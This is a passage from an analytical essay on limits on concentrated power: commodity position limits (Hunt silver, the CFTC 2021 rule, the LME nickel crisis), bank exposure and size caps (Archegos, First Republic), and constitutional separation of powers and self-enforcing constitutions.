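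The Hunts lost more than $1 billion, so their breach was unprofitable even without a cap. The stronger argument for an earlier limit is therefore that it would have contained the damage, even if the Hunts had been certain that silver would keep rising. If the limit had covered only futures, they could still have bought bullion with their own money, but they would have had less cash from futures gains to spend on it.

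Setting the limits late also made the exchanges' motives look suspect. The Hunts complained that some exchange governors, or their employers, had bet on falling silver prices and so stood to gain from the restrictions. A CFTC review found no evidence proving a conflict of interest. An exchange can more easily defend a limit if it adopts the limit before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

### The American rule of 2021

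In October 1981 the CFTC required exchanges to set position limits on every futures contract. Berkovitz recounts that the CFTC argued that a large enough position can move prices whatever its owner intends, and that a market has a limited capacity to absorb a sudden sale. This reasoning applies to honest speculators as well as to traders trying to corner a market. From 1992 the CFTC let exchanges replace the limits on many contracts outside the delivery month, known as the spot month, with accountability levels. A trader who reaches an accountability level must explain the position, and the exchange can order the trader to stop adding to it.

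After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the CFTC to extend federal limits beyond farm commodities. A court struck down most of the agency's first attempt in 2012, and the agency withdrew three later proposals. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*, published in January 2021, set spot-month limits on futures in 25 commodities. Nine are farm contracts that already had federal limits, and the other 16 include metals and energy. The rule also covers "economically equivalent" swaps, which are private contracts that closely match the futures.

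The spot-month limits are at or below 25% of estimated deliverable supply, which would allow each trader 25 contracts in the wheat example. A corner is profitable only above 200 contracts in an ordinary year, so more than eight traders at the limit would have to collude, or more than four in the bad year. The limit therefore leaves a wide margin for misjudging supply, provided that one person can't hold the limit in each of several accounts. The CFTC's aggregation rules address this by combining all positions whose trading a person controls, or in which they own at least 10%, unless an exemption applies.

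Hedgers can exceed the limits because they need contracts in proportion to their business. A grain company that owns ten million bushels may need to sell ten million bushels of futures, and a gain on one roughly offsets a loss on the other. The rule lists types of hedge that are automatically exempt from federal limits. For any other type, a trader can apply to the exchange and exceed the federal limit once the exchange approves. The CFTC then has ten business days to object, or two if the need arose suddenly.

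Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Dan Berkovitz, objected that a trader with a "sudden or unforeseen" hedging need could exceed the limit first and apply up to five days later. If the CFTC rejected the application, it would not punish the trader as long as he had applied in good faith. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, had advised against this leniency because, in its experience, the risk of being found in violation discouraged traders from using late applications to hold oversized positions. A trader who only has to sell the excess faces no fine, so whether the limit deters him depends on how strictly the CFTC interprets good faith.

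Rostin Behnam, the other dissenter, argued that Congress had asked for limits, but that the rule gave the 16 new commodities only accountability levels outside the spot month. He also thought it was too early to finish the rule while the CFTC was still studying the events of April 2020, when an expiring crude oil contract fell to minus $37.63 a barrel. Some commenters blamed speculators who could not take delivery and had to sell at any price.

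In *Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Final Rule*, Stump (2020) defends the reliance on exchanges. She argues that exchanges know their traders and current hedging practice better than the CFTC does, and that a company cannot suspend its business while officials learn how it works. These are good reasons to let exchanges judge hedges quickly, but they don't justify letting a trader who misuses the process escape a penalty.

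### Pirrong's case for punishment instead

Craig Pirrong, a finance professor who studies commodity markets, thinks regulators have chosen the wrong remedy for corners. In a 1994 article, he argues that punishment after the fact works best when an offence is easy to detect, the offender can afford the penalty and knows he is doing wrong, and a trial is cheap. Burglary often fails these tests, because burglars hide their tracks and have little money. Pirrong thinks a corner passes all of them. The price at the delivery point jumps and then collapses, goods pour in and are shipped out again, and only a wealthy trader who deliberately demanded too many deliveries could have caused this. A large enough fine should therefore make corners rare, so few trials would be needed.

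Position limits restrict every large speculator, including those who never intend to corner a market. Large speculators are often the people best able to bear the risks that farmers and manufacturers want to shed. They may also know more than others about supply, and their trading moves prices towards what that knowledge implies. Pirrong adds that a market's vulnerability changes constantly and that the relevant information is scattered among many traders. A regulator will therefore often set limits that are much stricter than necessary, and will sometimes set limits that are too loose to work.

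He also objects to emergency orders like those used in the silver market. Regulators who intervene before a contract expires cannot yet see whether the price will collapse afterwards, so they are more likely to mistake a real shortage for a corner. Even a well-timed order only brings the price back to its competitive level, which leaves the trader with an ordinary profit. Since the trader gets the corner's profit whenever regulators fail to act, he has little reason not to try.

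His 2007 model makes the drawback of limits explicit. Hedgers in many places want to sell futures, and small speculators will buy some, but they dislike risk and demand a discount. One large speculator does not mind risk, so he can take on much of it. Nobody knows in advance how plentiful supply will be when the contracts expire. If supply is tight enough, the large speculator squeezes the market, and otherwise he sells at the competitive price. Everyone can see his position, so the squeeze does not depend on secrecy.

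In Pirrong's model, the possibility of a squeeze makes futures a less reliable hedge, because their price can jump at the delivery point while prices elsewhere don't change. Limiting the large speculator's position makes squeezes rarer and milder, but it also forces hedgers to keep more risk or pass it to people who charge more to bear it. When Pirrong solves the model numerically, this loss outweighs the benefit. Halving the large speculator's position never raises total welfare, and it does more harm when hedgers want to sell more. A rule that prevents squeezes at delivery without restricting positions does better, because the speculator then buys more contracts and takes on more of the hedgers' risk.

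The model shows that a limit can do net harm, which supporters of limits sometimes overlook. It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. The model has only one large speculator, so a limit on him removes risk-bearing that several capped speculators might have supplied between them. He also never runs out of money, and nobody has to guarantee his trades, so the model leaves out the danger to brokers and banks that alarmed Volcker. It also compares limits with an ideal alternative in which punishment deters squeezes perfectly.

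### The record of punishment

Prosecutions have been much less effective than that ideal, and Pirrong supplies much of the evidence. In July 1973 the price of an expiring corn contract rose 30% on its last day of trading, and corn for immediate sale was 30% cheaper right afterwards. Pirrong says anyone can detect these signs of a corner. Yet in 1982 the CFTC cleared the accused trader, the Indiana Farm Bureau, after doubting that prices alone could prove manipulation. It also held that a trader who bought contracts for an honest reason could later exploit a shortage. In another case, the CFTC counted almost all the wheat in the United States as deliverable in Chicago, although most of it was uneconomic to ship there.

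Pirrong blames these rulings on bad economics. He wants Congress to ban the exercise of market power at delivery and to endorse statistical tests for it. But the chance of punishment is what deters traders, and a corner that is obvious to an economist may still be unlikely to end in a conviction. Pirrong also concedes that the collapse of enforcement led to no "manipulation explosion", and credits the preventive measures still in place, which include limits. This is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because he opposes limits.

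The Hunt case tests his assumption that cornerers can afford the penalty. The CFTC took nearly five years to file its complaint, partly because many of the trades took place in London and Zurich. The law allowed penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. An official expected penalties of several hundred thousand dollars per defendant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. One of the accused was living in Brazil, out of the CFTC's reach.

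In April 1980 a valuation for the rescue loan put Bunker Hunt's assets at $2.9 billion. The SEC staff noted that using another bank's estimate of his Arctic oil licences would reduce that figure by 40%. By 1988 he was bankrupt. The next year he agreed to a ban from commodity trading and a $10 million fine, then the largest in the CFTC's history, without admitting or denying the charges. The CFTC could claim only $1.5 million from the bankruptcy. It had to wait for the rest until he inherited money, on which the tax authorities had first claim.

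Private lawsuits added considerably to the punishment. Minpeco, a Peruvian minerals company that had bet on lower silver prices, claimed $250 million in losses and asked for triple damages, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a history of the episode. Taxes and private judgments were due to take most of Bunker Hunt's remaining fortune. A trader who foresaw all of this might well have been deterred, although few would expect a falling oil price and a tax dispute to ruin them as well.

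How large a penalty a trader can pay depends on whether his corner succeeds. A trader who succeeds can pay a large fine from the profits if convicted, which fits Pirrong's argument, but one who fails may already have lost the money that would have paid for the damage. A position limit helps in both cases because it reduces the profit from a successful corner and the losses a failed one can impose on others.

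Prosecutors have since done better in some cases. In 2019 the food companies Kraft and Mondelez agreed to pay $16 million to settle a CFTC complaint that they had made $5.4 million by manipulating wheat prices in 2011. A fine three times the gain deters if the chance of being caught is above about one in three. But this fine took eight years to obtain, even though the companies were solvent and within easy reach of American courts.

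Limits can also make punishment more likely, which weakens the contrast Pirrong draws between limits and punishment. To prove manipulation, the CFTC has to show that a price was artificial and that the trader caused it on purpose, whereas to prove that he broke a position limit it mostly has to count his contracts and show which accounts he controlled. In the soybean case, the CFTC could act on the size of the Hunts' holdings alone.

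Limits can also fail. Federal limits on soybean positions had existed since 1951, but in 1989 the Italian company Ferruzzi built a huge position, much of it under a hedging exemption. That July, the Chicago Board of Trade had to order large traders to reduce their positions before the contract expired. The exemption is necessary, but it makes compliance depend on what a company's business requires, which can be disputed, rather than on a simple count of contracts.

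### Positions the exchange could not see

A position limit does little if nobody can see a trader's whole position, as the London Metal Exchange (LME) learned in March 2022. Nickel prices were already rising after Russia's invasion of Ukraine when traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy back their contracts. The price more than tripled within two trading days and passed $100,000 a tonne on 8 March. Tsingshan, a Chinese stainless-steel producer, had the largest bet on a fall, having reportedly sold about 150,000 tonnes short. About a fifth of that was on the exchange. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which protected themselves by selling nickel on the LME in their own names.

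The exchange could therefore see short positions at several banks without knowing that a single client held a large share of them. It suspended trading and cancelled all of that day's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion, because it feared that the losses would bankrupt several of its members. Traders who had made money that morning lost their profits, and two of them, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued unsuccessfully.

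The nickel crisis was a squeeze on short sellers and did not require anyone to plan a corner, because buying by trapped sellers can drive up a price by itself. A limit on short positions could have reduced the danger, but only if it had applied to Tsingshan's combined position across its banks. Tsingshan might also have claimed an exemption as a nickel producer, although most of its nickel was not a type it could deliver to the LME. The exchange has since required its members to report private metal contracts every week and has limited daily price moves. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million over its handling of the crisis.

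### Britain hands the limits to the exchanges

Until 6 July 2026, the FCA set position limits under rules inherited from the European Union. Since then, British exchanges have set them for contracts that the FCA considers critical, under the FCA's supervision. Exchanges must also set accountability levels and can ask traders about related positions held elsewhere, which addresses the gap exposed by the nickel crisis.

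The argument for this change is the one Stump made in Washington. An exchange sees trading every day and can adjust a limit when a harvest fails or a warehouse empties, which partly answers Pirrong's complaint that regulators know too little. But exchanges earn fees from trading and depend on the firms they police. American exchanges were reluctant to restrict silver speculation before 1980. On 26 March 1980, a day after the struggling broker Bache asked for relief, Comex cut the deposits it required on silver contracts by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache. SEC staff thought it wrong that an exchange could weaken a safeguard to help particular firms.

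The British rules also widen the exemptions. A bank that takes on a commercial client's hedge can now pass it on to the exchange without counting it towards the bank's own limit. This is reasonable, since the bank is not speculating, but Tsingshan's trades also reached the LME through banks in this way. The exemption is safe only if the exchange identifies the client and adds up the client's positions across all banks.

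The regime has been running for only five months, which is too short to show whether exchanges will lower limits quickly enough in a shortage or enforce them against the customers who trade the most.

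## Exposure and size limits in banking

Unlike position limits, which restrict what a trader can gain, the main exposure limit in banking restricts what a lender can lose. Under an international standard, a bank may not have more than a quarter of its core capital at stake with one borrower, which helps it survive that borrower's failure. The United States also limits size by stopping a bank from passing 10% of the country's deposits by buying other banks. This restrains the growth of the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

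### Surviving one default

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* limits an internationally active bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital at all times. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The limit is 15% between two of the world's most important banks, because large losses at one can raise doubts about the others. The committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors, whose countries write the standard into their own law and may make it stricter.

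Suppose a bank has $10 billion of Tier 1 capital. If it lends $12 billion to a shipping company that repays nothing, the loss wipes out its capital and the bank fails. Under the limit, it can lend the company at most $2.5 billion. A total loss then leaves it with $7.5 billion of capital, and it can stay open. Because the limit is a share of capital, the cap on each of its other exposures falls to just under $1.9 billion. Four borrowers at the original limit could still make the bank fail if they all defaulted together.

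Ordinary capital rules do not prevent the $12 billion loan. They require more capital for riskier loans, but the minimum is calculated as if a bank's lending consisted of countless tiny loans, so that no single default mattered much.

The limit also preserves the lender's ability to punish a borrower that breaches the loan agreement. If a bank with $10 billion of capital has lent $12 billion to one borrower, that borrower can demand easier terms, because the bank would fail if it wrote off the loan. If the loan were $2.5 billion, the bank could survive the loss, so it could refuse and go to court.

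The exact level is harder to justify. *Large Exposures Framework*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, calls the limit rather arbitrary because it is the same for safe and risky borrowers and ignores the chance that unconnected borrowers will default together. But a simple limit has an advantage as a backstop because it still works when the bank has misjudged a borrower's risk.

### Who counts as one borrower

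The shipping company's owner might try to get round the limit by borrowing through five companies, so the Basel standard treats connected borrowers as one. Companies are connected if one controls another, and the standard presumes control when one company owns more than half of the other's votes. They are also connected if financial trouble at one would probably cause trouble at the other. Signs of this include one firm getting at least half of its income from the other, or both expecting to repay their loans from the same source. This definition of connection is broader than the one used for aggregation in commodity markets, which depends on ownership and control.

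A bank must look for economic links between a borrower and others whenever its exposure to that borrower exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital, which is $500 million in the example. It can still treat two linked firms as separate borrowers if it shows its supervisor that one could find other customers or funding in time to survive the other's default. The bank is responsible for finding these links itself, even though finding one may force it to turn away business.

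A bank must report every exposure of 10% or more of its capital to its supervisor. Some collateral reduces the exposure, but buildings do not. If another company guarantees the loan, the bank counts the guaranteed part as an exposure to the guarantor. Exposures to governments are exempt from the size limit, so a bank can still hold so many of one country's bonds that a default could make it fail.

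### Archegos and its many lenders

The Basel limit applies to each bank separately. It combines the debts of connected borrowers at one bank, but doesn't include what they owe other banks. If six banks have $10 billion of capital each, a single client can owe each of them $2.5 billion, or $15 billion in total, without exceeding the limit at any bank.

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, traded mainly through swaps. In a typical swap, the bank buys shares and pays the client any rise in their price, while the client pays the bank for any fall. The client also leaves a deposit, called margin, to protect the bank if the client can't pay. Archegos could therefore build up huge bets at several banks at once without owning the shares itself.

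Credit Suisse lost more on Archegos than any other bank, and its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews. In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins on its swaps, arguing that another bank offered better terms, and Credit Suisse cut them from an average of 20% to 7.5%. If every bank had required 20%, $10 billion of Archegos's own money could have supported $50 billion of positions, compared with $133 billion at 7.5%.

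The margin on Archegos's swaps was also fixed in dollars, so it covered a smaller percentage of the position as share prices rose. A deposit of $7.50 on $100 of shares covers only 5% of their value once they rise to $150. By September 2020 the average margin had fallen to 5.9%.

Credit Suisse set its own limits on Archegos, which were far stricter than the Basel standard required. One capped the potential loss at $20 million, estimated without the worst 5% of cases. The other capped the loss in a simulated market crash at $250 million. By August 2020 the two estimated losses were about $530 million and $800 million. The bank then replaced the simulated crash with a milder scenario called "Bad Week", but Archegos still exceeded the limit. In early 2021 the bank lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million.

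In February 2021 staff calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion if its swaps followed the same margin rules as its ordinary share trading. The head of the unit responsible for margins, who had previously handled Archegos as a salesman, asked for gentler rules. The resulting proposal would have required about $1.3 billion, but Archegos ignored it and kept cancelling calls about it. Between 11 and 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion of spare margin to Archegos.

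The next week, shares in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, began to fall. On 25 March Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. About a sixth of the positions were at Credit Suisse. The banks refused to give Archegos time to sell gradually, and it defaulted the next day. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

A loss of that size would have reached the Basel limit only at a bank with $22 billion of Tier 1 capital or less, and Credit Suisse had far more. The standard also counts a swap by what the bank might lose if the client defaulted, after allowing for collateral, rather than by the full value of the shares. The Basel limit therefore could not have done much to prevent the loss. It is meant to keep a bank from failing, so it still allows large losses that the bank can survive.

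Nobody capped Archegos's total positions across its banks. Each bank's risk depended on that total, because when several banks have to sell the same shares at once, each gets a lower price. According to the inquiry into Credit Suisse's losses, Archegos probably deceived the bank about the size of its positions. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud and market manipulation.

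But Credit Suisse's loss was only partly due to ignorance. In December 2020 Archegos told the bank that its five largest bets were worth about $17 billion, or 175% of its wealth. By February an analyst was worried that other banks held the same positions and might force Archegos to sell by raising their margin requirements. The inquiry concludes that the bank's systems had identified the risk but staff failed to act.

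Competition between the banks helps explain why. When risk staff suggested asking for another $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". A bank that enforces a strict limit alone may lose the client to a rival, leaving the client's total position unchanged. A limit on the client's total across all banks would remove this worry, but someone would need the power to collect every bank's figures and enforce the limit.

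The inquiry found no fraud or ill intent by Credit Suisse's staff. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank punished 23 people, ousted nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, just over 1% of the loss. Some scepticism is reasonable because the bank paid for the inquiry. The commentary *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* notes that the inquiry's findings largely supported the bank's initial response, but adds that American and British regulators also sharply criticised how the bank ran the division that dealt with Archegos.

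### Selling First Republic to the largest bank

The *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* bars the Federal Reserve from approving the purchase of a bank in another state if the buyer and its affiliates together control, or would then control, more than 10% of all deposits at insured American banks. A bank may pass 10% by attracting customers, but after that it can't buy a healthy bank in another state. Civic Source's *Section 1852* reproduces a second cap, which stops a financial company from making an acquisition that would take it past 10% of all financial companies' liabilities.

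Regulators can waive both caps when the bank being sold is failing. In spring 2023 the failures of other banks set off a run on First Republic, a San Francisco bank with $229 billion in assets. California's regulator closed it on 1 May. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and sells failed banks, immediately sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank. American Banker's *Bipartisan agreement emerges on bank resolution reform* reports that JPMorgan's bid relied on the exception to the deposit cap.

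JPMorgan took on $92 billion of deposits, $173 billion of loans and $30 billion of securities from First Republic, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). The FDIC agreed to cover 80% of losses on home loans for seven years and on commercial loans for five, and to lend JPMorgan $50 billion at a fixed rate, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Announces that JPMorgan Chase Assumes All Deposits*. The FDIC first expected the failure to cost its insurance fund about $13 billion. The FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* gives a final estimate of $15.6 billion.

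The exception was especially important because the law generally requires the FDIC to choose the bid that costs the fund least. Congress adopted this rule after the bank failures of the 1980s, when the government increased its losses by keeping failing banks open. The rule protects the fund, but it doesn't account for the damage that could follow if the buyer itself failed years later. Once regulators waive the cap, a giant bank can win by offering slightly more than a smaller one.

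FDIC staff handled the sale without a board vote. Board member Jonathan McKernan objected that the board should have voted on the record, according to Banking Dive. He proposed requiring a vote on the sale of any failed bank with $50 billion or more in assets. Such a vote would at least make board members answerable for letting the largest bank grow.

### Whether size makes banks safer

JPMorgan Chase (2023) argued that its financial strength protected all of First Republic's depositors, including those with balances above the FDIC's insurance limit, and that competitive bidding kept the deposit insurance fund's costs down. The argument has some merit. A large bank with customers across the country can absorb a loss that would ruin a local lender, and it can save money by merging branches and computer systems. During a panic, depositors may also trust a large, familiar bank more than a medium-sized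 one that has just doubled in size.

But the auction shows only that JPMorgan's offer was the cheapest for the fund that weekend. Some of the savings also came at others' expense. Stephen Lynch, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, told the House that JPMorgan soon planned to close a quarter of First Republic's 84 branches and that about 1,000 employees lost their jobs (Congressional Record, 2026).

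A larger bank can pay a larger fine, so it is less likely to be judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. But the authorities' most severe punishment is to close the bank, and that threat becomes harder to believe as the bank grows. The FDIC could close First Republic partly because JPMorgan, a much larger bank, was available to buy it. No American bank is large enough to buy JPMorgan, which had nearly $4 trillion of assets at the time of the sale and was approaching $5 trillion by July 2026. A bank that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid large risks.

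Switzerland had faced the same problem weeks before the First Republic sale. When customers fled Credit Suisse in March 2023, the government arranged its sale to UBS, the country's largest bank. This ended the immediate panic but left Switzerland with a larger bank that would be even harder to close.

The deposit cap restrains JPMorgan between crises by preventing it from buying a healthy rival in another state. But First Republic's loans and securities equal only about a fifth of the roughly $1 trillion that JPMorgan has added since 2023. Even without the exception for failing banks, the cap would probably not have prevented most of this growth.

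### Making the cap harder to waive

On 14 July 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed Lynch's *Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act* (2026), which would narrow the exception, and sent it to the Senate. Under the bill, regulators could waive the caps only if they had clear and convincing evidence that the sale was necessary to prevent serious economic or financial disruption, and had received no qualified bid from a bank within the caps. They would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days. The FDIC would exclude bids that broke the caps from its search for the cheapest option.

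Lynch says several medium-sized banks wanted to buy First Republic, so the bill might well have changed the sale. It is less clear whether their bids would have qualified. The bidder would have to be well capitalized and well managed, and the combined bank would also have to be well capitalized. A medium-sized bank taking on $229 billion of troubled assets would find these requirements hard to meet, although FDIC help on the scale JPMorgan received would make it easier.

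The main drawback is cost. Whether a bid qualifies depends on the bidder's health, not the price. A medium-sized bank that knew the largest banks were excluded could therefore offer less, as long as it still outbid its remaining rivals and its offer cost the insurance fund less than liquidating the failed bank. The fund would pay the difference. Supporters of the bill should expect this cost, though it may be reasonable for keeping the largest banks from growing.

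The exception would also remain for the worst crises, when no smaller bank can bid. This seems hard to avoid, because a regulator with one willing buyer and millions of frightened depositors will look for a way to approve the sale. Reporting to Congress a month later would not undo the sale. A cap on size can hold in an emergency only if the authorities have already prepared an alternative buyer or a way to sell the bank in pieces.

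A second bill, from Republican congressman Mike Flood, would let the FDIC accept a more expensive bid when the cheapest one would make the biggest banks bigger. The House Financial Services Committee approved it unanimously in December 2025.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to scale back the plans that big banks must prepare for their own failure and to lower the fees they pay for deposit insurance (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). The agency cites the good health of the insurance fund. But thinner plans could make it harder to sell a failed bank in pieces, and lower fees would leave less money to cover the extra cost of choosing a smaller buyer.

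## Separation of powers and the stakes of holding office

Regulators, backed by courts and police, enforce the limits on traders and banks. A national government commands the police, so nobody outside it can reliably enforce limits on its powers. The designers of a constitution therefore have to cap what each office can do and ensure that someone within the government is able and willing to defend the cap.

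### Madison's rival offices

James Madison addressed this problem in early 1788 in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays supporting the proposed American constitution. Critics complained that the draft mixed powers that should be separate, because the president could veto bills and the Senate had a say in appointments. In Federalist 47, Madison agrees that one body holding all legislative, executive and judicial power would be a tyranny. But he argues that Montesquieu, the French theorist the critics cited, objected only to one branch holding the whole power of another.

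Federalist 48 argues that some overlap between the branches is necessary. Several American states had written a separation of powers into their constitutions, but their legislatures had taken over executive and judicial business anyway. Madison calls these boundaries "parchment barriers". His remedy, in Federalist 51, is to give the officials in each branch "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The veto is one of the means. The motive is an official's attachment to the power of his own office, so a president with no interest in constitutional principle may still defend the constitution to protect his position. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he also wanted to divide it into two houses with different methods of election.

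Separation of powers works only if officials would rather fight each other than share the proceeds of abuse. Madison gave reasons to expect this, but he did not work out under what conditions it would happen.

### Why both branches must agree

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, treat a constitution as an incomplete contract. It specifies who makes decisions but not what they decide, which leaves room for officials to enrich themselves. They model elections as the main discipline on officials and ask what separate branches add.

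As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a single ruler controls $100 million of public money each term, and voters can punish him only by voting him out. He values each term's income at 80% of the previous term's. If he keeps all the money, he gets $100 million and loses office. Staying in office indefinitely and keeping $20 million a term is also worth $100 million to him. Voters therefore have to let him keep $20 million a term, because if they insisted on less, he would do better to take everything and leave. In the compliance condition, F is zero here, so only R, the value of staying in office, deters him from taking everything.

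If voters elect two officials who can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent, each can take whatever the other leaves. To make restraint worthwhile, voters have to let each official keep about $16.7 million a term, so the total rises to about $33 million. Dividing power this way makes the abuse worse, because voters have to pay both officials for restraint. In a companion paper, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) call this a "common pool" problem and warn that it can make separation of powers harmful to voters.

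The result changes if both officials have a say over the same money. Suppose the executive sets the total that the two may keep, and the legislature then decides how to divide it. The legislature moves last, so it would keep the whole amount. The executive foresees that setting a high total would gain it nothing and lose it the next election. Even a small reward for staying in office is enough to make the executive set the total near zero, and the legislature cannot raise it alone. Voters benefit because the executive, who would get none of the money, also wants a low total.

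Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, reach the same result in a one-round model with no later election. Each branch likes its own gains and dislikes the other's, so the executive sets the total at zero.

Collusion between the branches would undo this. If the legislature could make a binding promise to share, the two branches would act like a single ruler, and voters would again have to let them keep $20 million. Such a promise is hard to enforce in a single round, but politicians who belong to the same party and work together for years can punish a partner who cheats. Madison's different methods of election are useful partly because they make the branches less likely to share an interest.

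Real constitutions can separate offices without creating this requirement to agree. Robinson and Torvik (2008) argue in *Endogenous Presidentialism* that presidential systems separate powers but do not necessarily have more checks than parliamentary ones. They assume that a president has more power over his own coalition than a prime minister does. In their model, presidential government leads to more self-enrichment and fewer public goods.

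*Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) compares the wealth of election winners with that of similar candidates who came second. In constituencies where other representatives provided little oversight, winners' assets grew 16% relative to those of the runners-up. Where oversight was strong, the study found no statistically significant gain. Comparing winners with runners-up is a good way to isolate the effect of holding office, since ambitious people may get richer whether or not they win. But winners may still have gained something under strong oversight, and places with many overlapping representatives may differ in other ways.

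### The cost of rivalry

An official with a motive to resist his rivals may also resist them when they are right. *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin* (Buisseret, 2013) models one politician who proposes policies and another who can veto them. Able proposers always produce good policies, while weak ones do so half the time. An able vetoer can tell whether a policy is good, but a weak one has to guess. Voters see how a policy turns out only if it passes, so a weak vetoer can block a policy to look discerning without voters finding out whether it was good.

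In Buisseret's model, this temptation is strongest when voters elect the two politicians separately. If one vote decides whether both stay in office, a politician whose veto damages the proposer's reputation may lose his own job too. Voters can then be better off with less choice. Buisseret quotes the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot on the vanity of legislators: "they are first if they vanquish; they are auxiliaries if they support". The model makes a strict separation of offices look less attractive, but it does not contradict Persson and colleagues because it deals with incompetence rather than theft.

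If checks block enough reforms, voters may choose to remove them. In Forteza and Pereyra's model, the legislature always prefers the status quo, so a reform can pass only if voters give the executive special powers, which also let him enrich himself. Suppose voters lose one unit from the wrong policy and 0.4 from the executive's corruption. If they keep the checks, they lose one unit when reform is needed. Removing the checks always loses them 0.4, plus one unit if the reform is wrong. Voters therefore do better to remove the checks if they think the chance that reform is needed is above 70%.

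A president can raise that estimate by campaigning for reform, provided voters believe he would do so only if reform were necessary. If he would campaign for it regardless, voters learn nothing from his campaign. They may still give him special powers if they were already convinced that reform was needed, and will then sometimes get both corruption and a harmful reform.

Forteza and Pereyra apply the model to Latin America. In 1999, 72% of Venezuelan voters approved a constitution that abolished one house of the legislature and gave President Hugo Chávez some of its powers. Rafael Correa won 64% for similar changes in Ecuador in 2008, and Evo Morales won 61% in Bolivia in 2009. These presidents were on the left, but Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina also weakened their supreme courts while pursuing free-market reforms. Frustration with blocked reform is a plausible common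 cause, but referendum totals cannot confirm it, since people may have voted for a popular leader without thinking much about checks.

These cases show a weakness that position limits and exposure limits have to a lesser degree. A president can ask the public to abolish the limits on him, which a trader cannot do with his position limit. The president is most likely to succeed when the limits are causing the most inconvenience.

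### Making it safe to lose

A constitution must also survive challenges from people who lose elections, some of whom may have the support of a region or an army. Most democratic constitutions fail. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of those adopted between 1789 and 2005 lasted no more than about 16 years.

Mittal and Weingast's *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) develops a theory of why some constitutions survive. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarizes the theory's three conditions. The limit condition requires a constitution to restrict what the government can do, so that the losing side has less to fear. The consensus condition requires rules clear enough for citizens to agree on when an official has broken them and to act together against that official. The adaptation condition requires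 the constitution to adjust to shocks such as new technology or population change.

The limit condition is a structural cap on the winner's power that also reduces the loser's incentive to rebel. A group that has just lost an election can gain from rebelling mainly by avoiding the losses the winner could impose on it, and the cap limits those losses.

*Constitution or Conflict?* (Grossman, 2002) provides a model for determining how tight the cap should be. Suppose two parties compete for $100 billion of spending each term. They have equal chances of winning an election, and equal chances of winning a civil war, but the winner of a war takes everything. Fighting costs each side $8 billion a term, and once war begins it returns every term. As before, each party values a term's income at 80% of the previous term's. The constitution limits both parties to the same share when they win an election.

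A party that has lost an election expects to average $50 billion a term in future if it keeps the peace. War would cost it $8 billion a term from now on, or $40 billion in present value, so it will accept as little as $10 billion this term. The winner could ignore the constitution's limit on its share and take all $100 billion, but war would then start next term and cost it $32 billion in present value. It will therefore respect the limit only if its share is at least $68 billion. Peace requires the constitution to allow the winner between $68 billion and $90 billion.

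If war costs each side only $5 billion a term, the loser demands at least $25 billion and the winner at least $80 billion. Together these demands exceed the whole budget, so no constitution can prevent war. Grossman finds more generally that a constitution can work only if neither side cares too much about the dispute relative to the cost of war, and neither has too large a military advantage.

The lower bound of $68 billion means that a cap can be too tight. An exchange can punish a trader who ignores a strict limit, but here the only punishment is the other party's refusal to keep the peace. If the constitution leaves the winner too little, he may prefer to take everything and face that punishment.

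Magna Carta may be an early example. King John accepted it in June 1215 under pressure from rebellious barons but disregarded it within 90 days, according to *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016). The 1215 text allowed a committee of 25 barons to seize the king's castles if he broke its terms. Later versions dropped that clause, and the charter of 1225 lasted. Leeson and Suarez argue that a promise fails if it leaves a ruler so little authority that he would rather risk being overthrown than keep it. They find that only the reissued charter met the conditions for being self-enforcing, though they do not claim that this fully explains its survival.

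### Free states and slave states

The main American example of the limit condition is a cap that protected slavery. Weingast (2002), in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, argues that the southern states would not have joined or remained in the Union without security for their property in enslaved people. The Constitution protected slaveholders by barring Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808 and by requiring the return of those who escaped. It also counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allocating House seats, which gave slaveholding states more seats.

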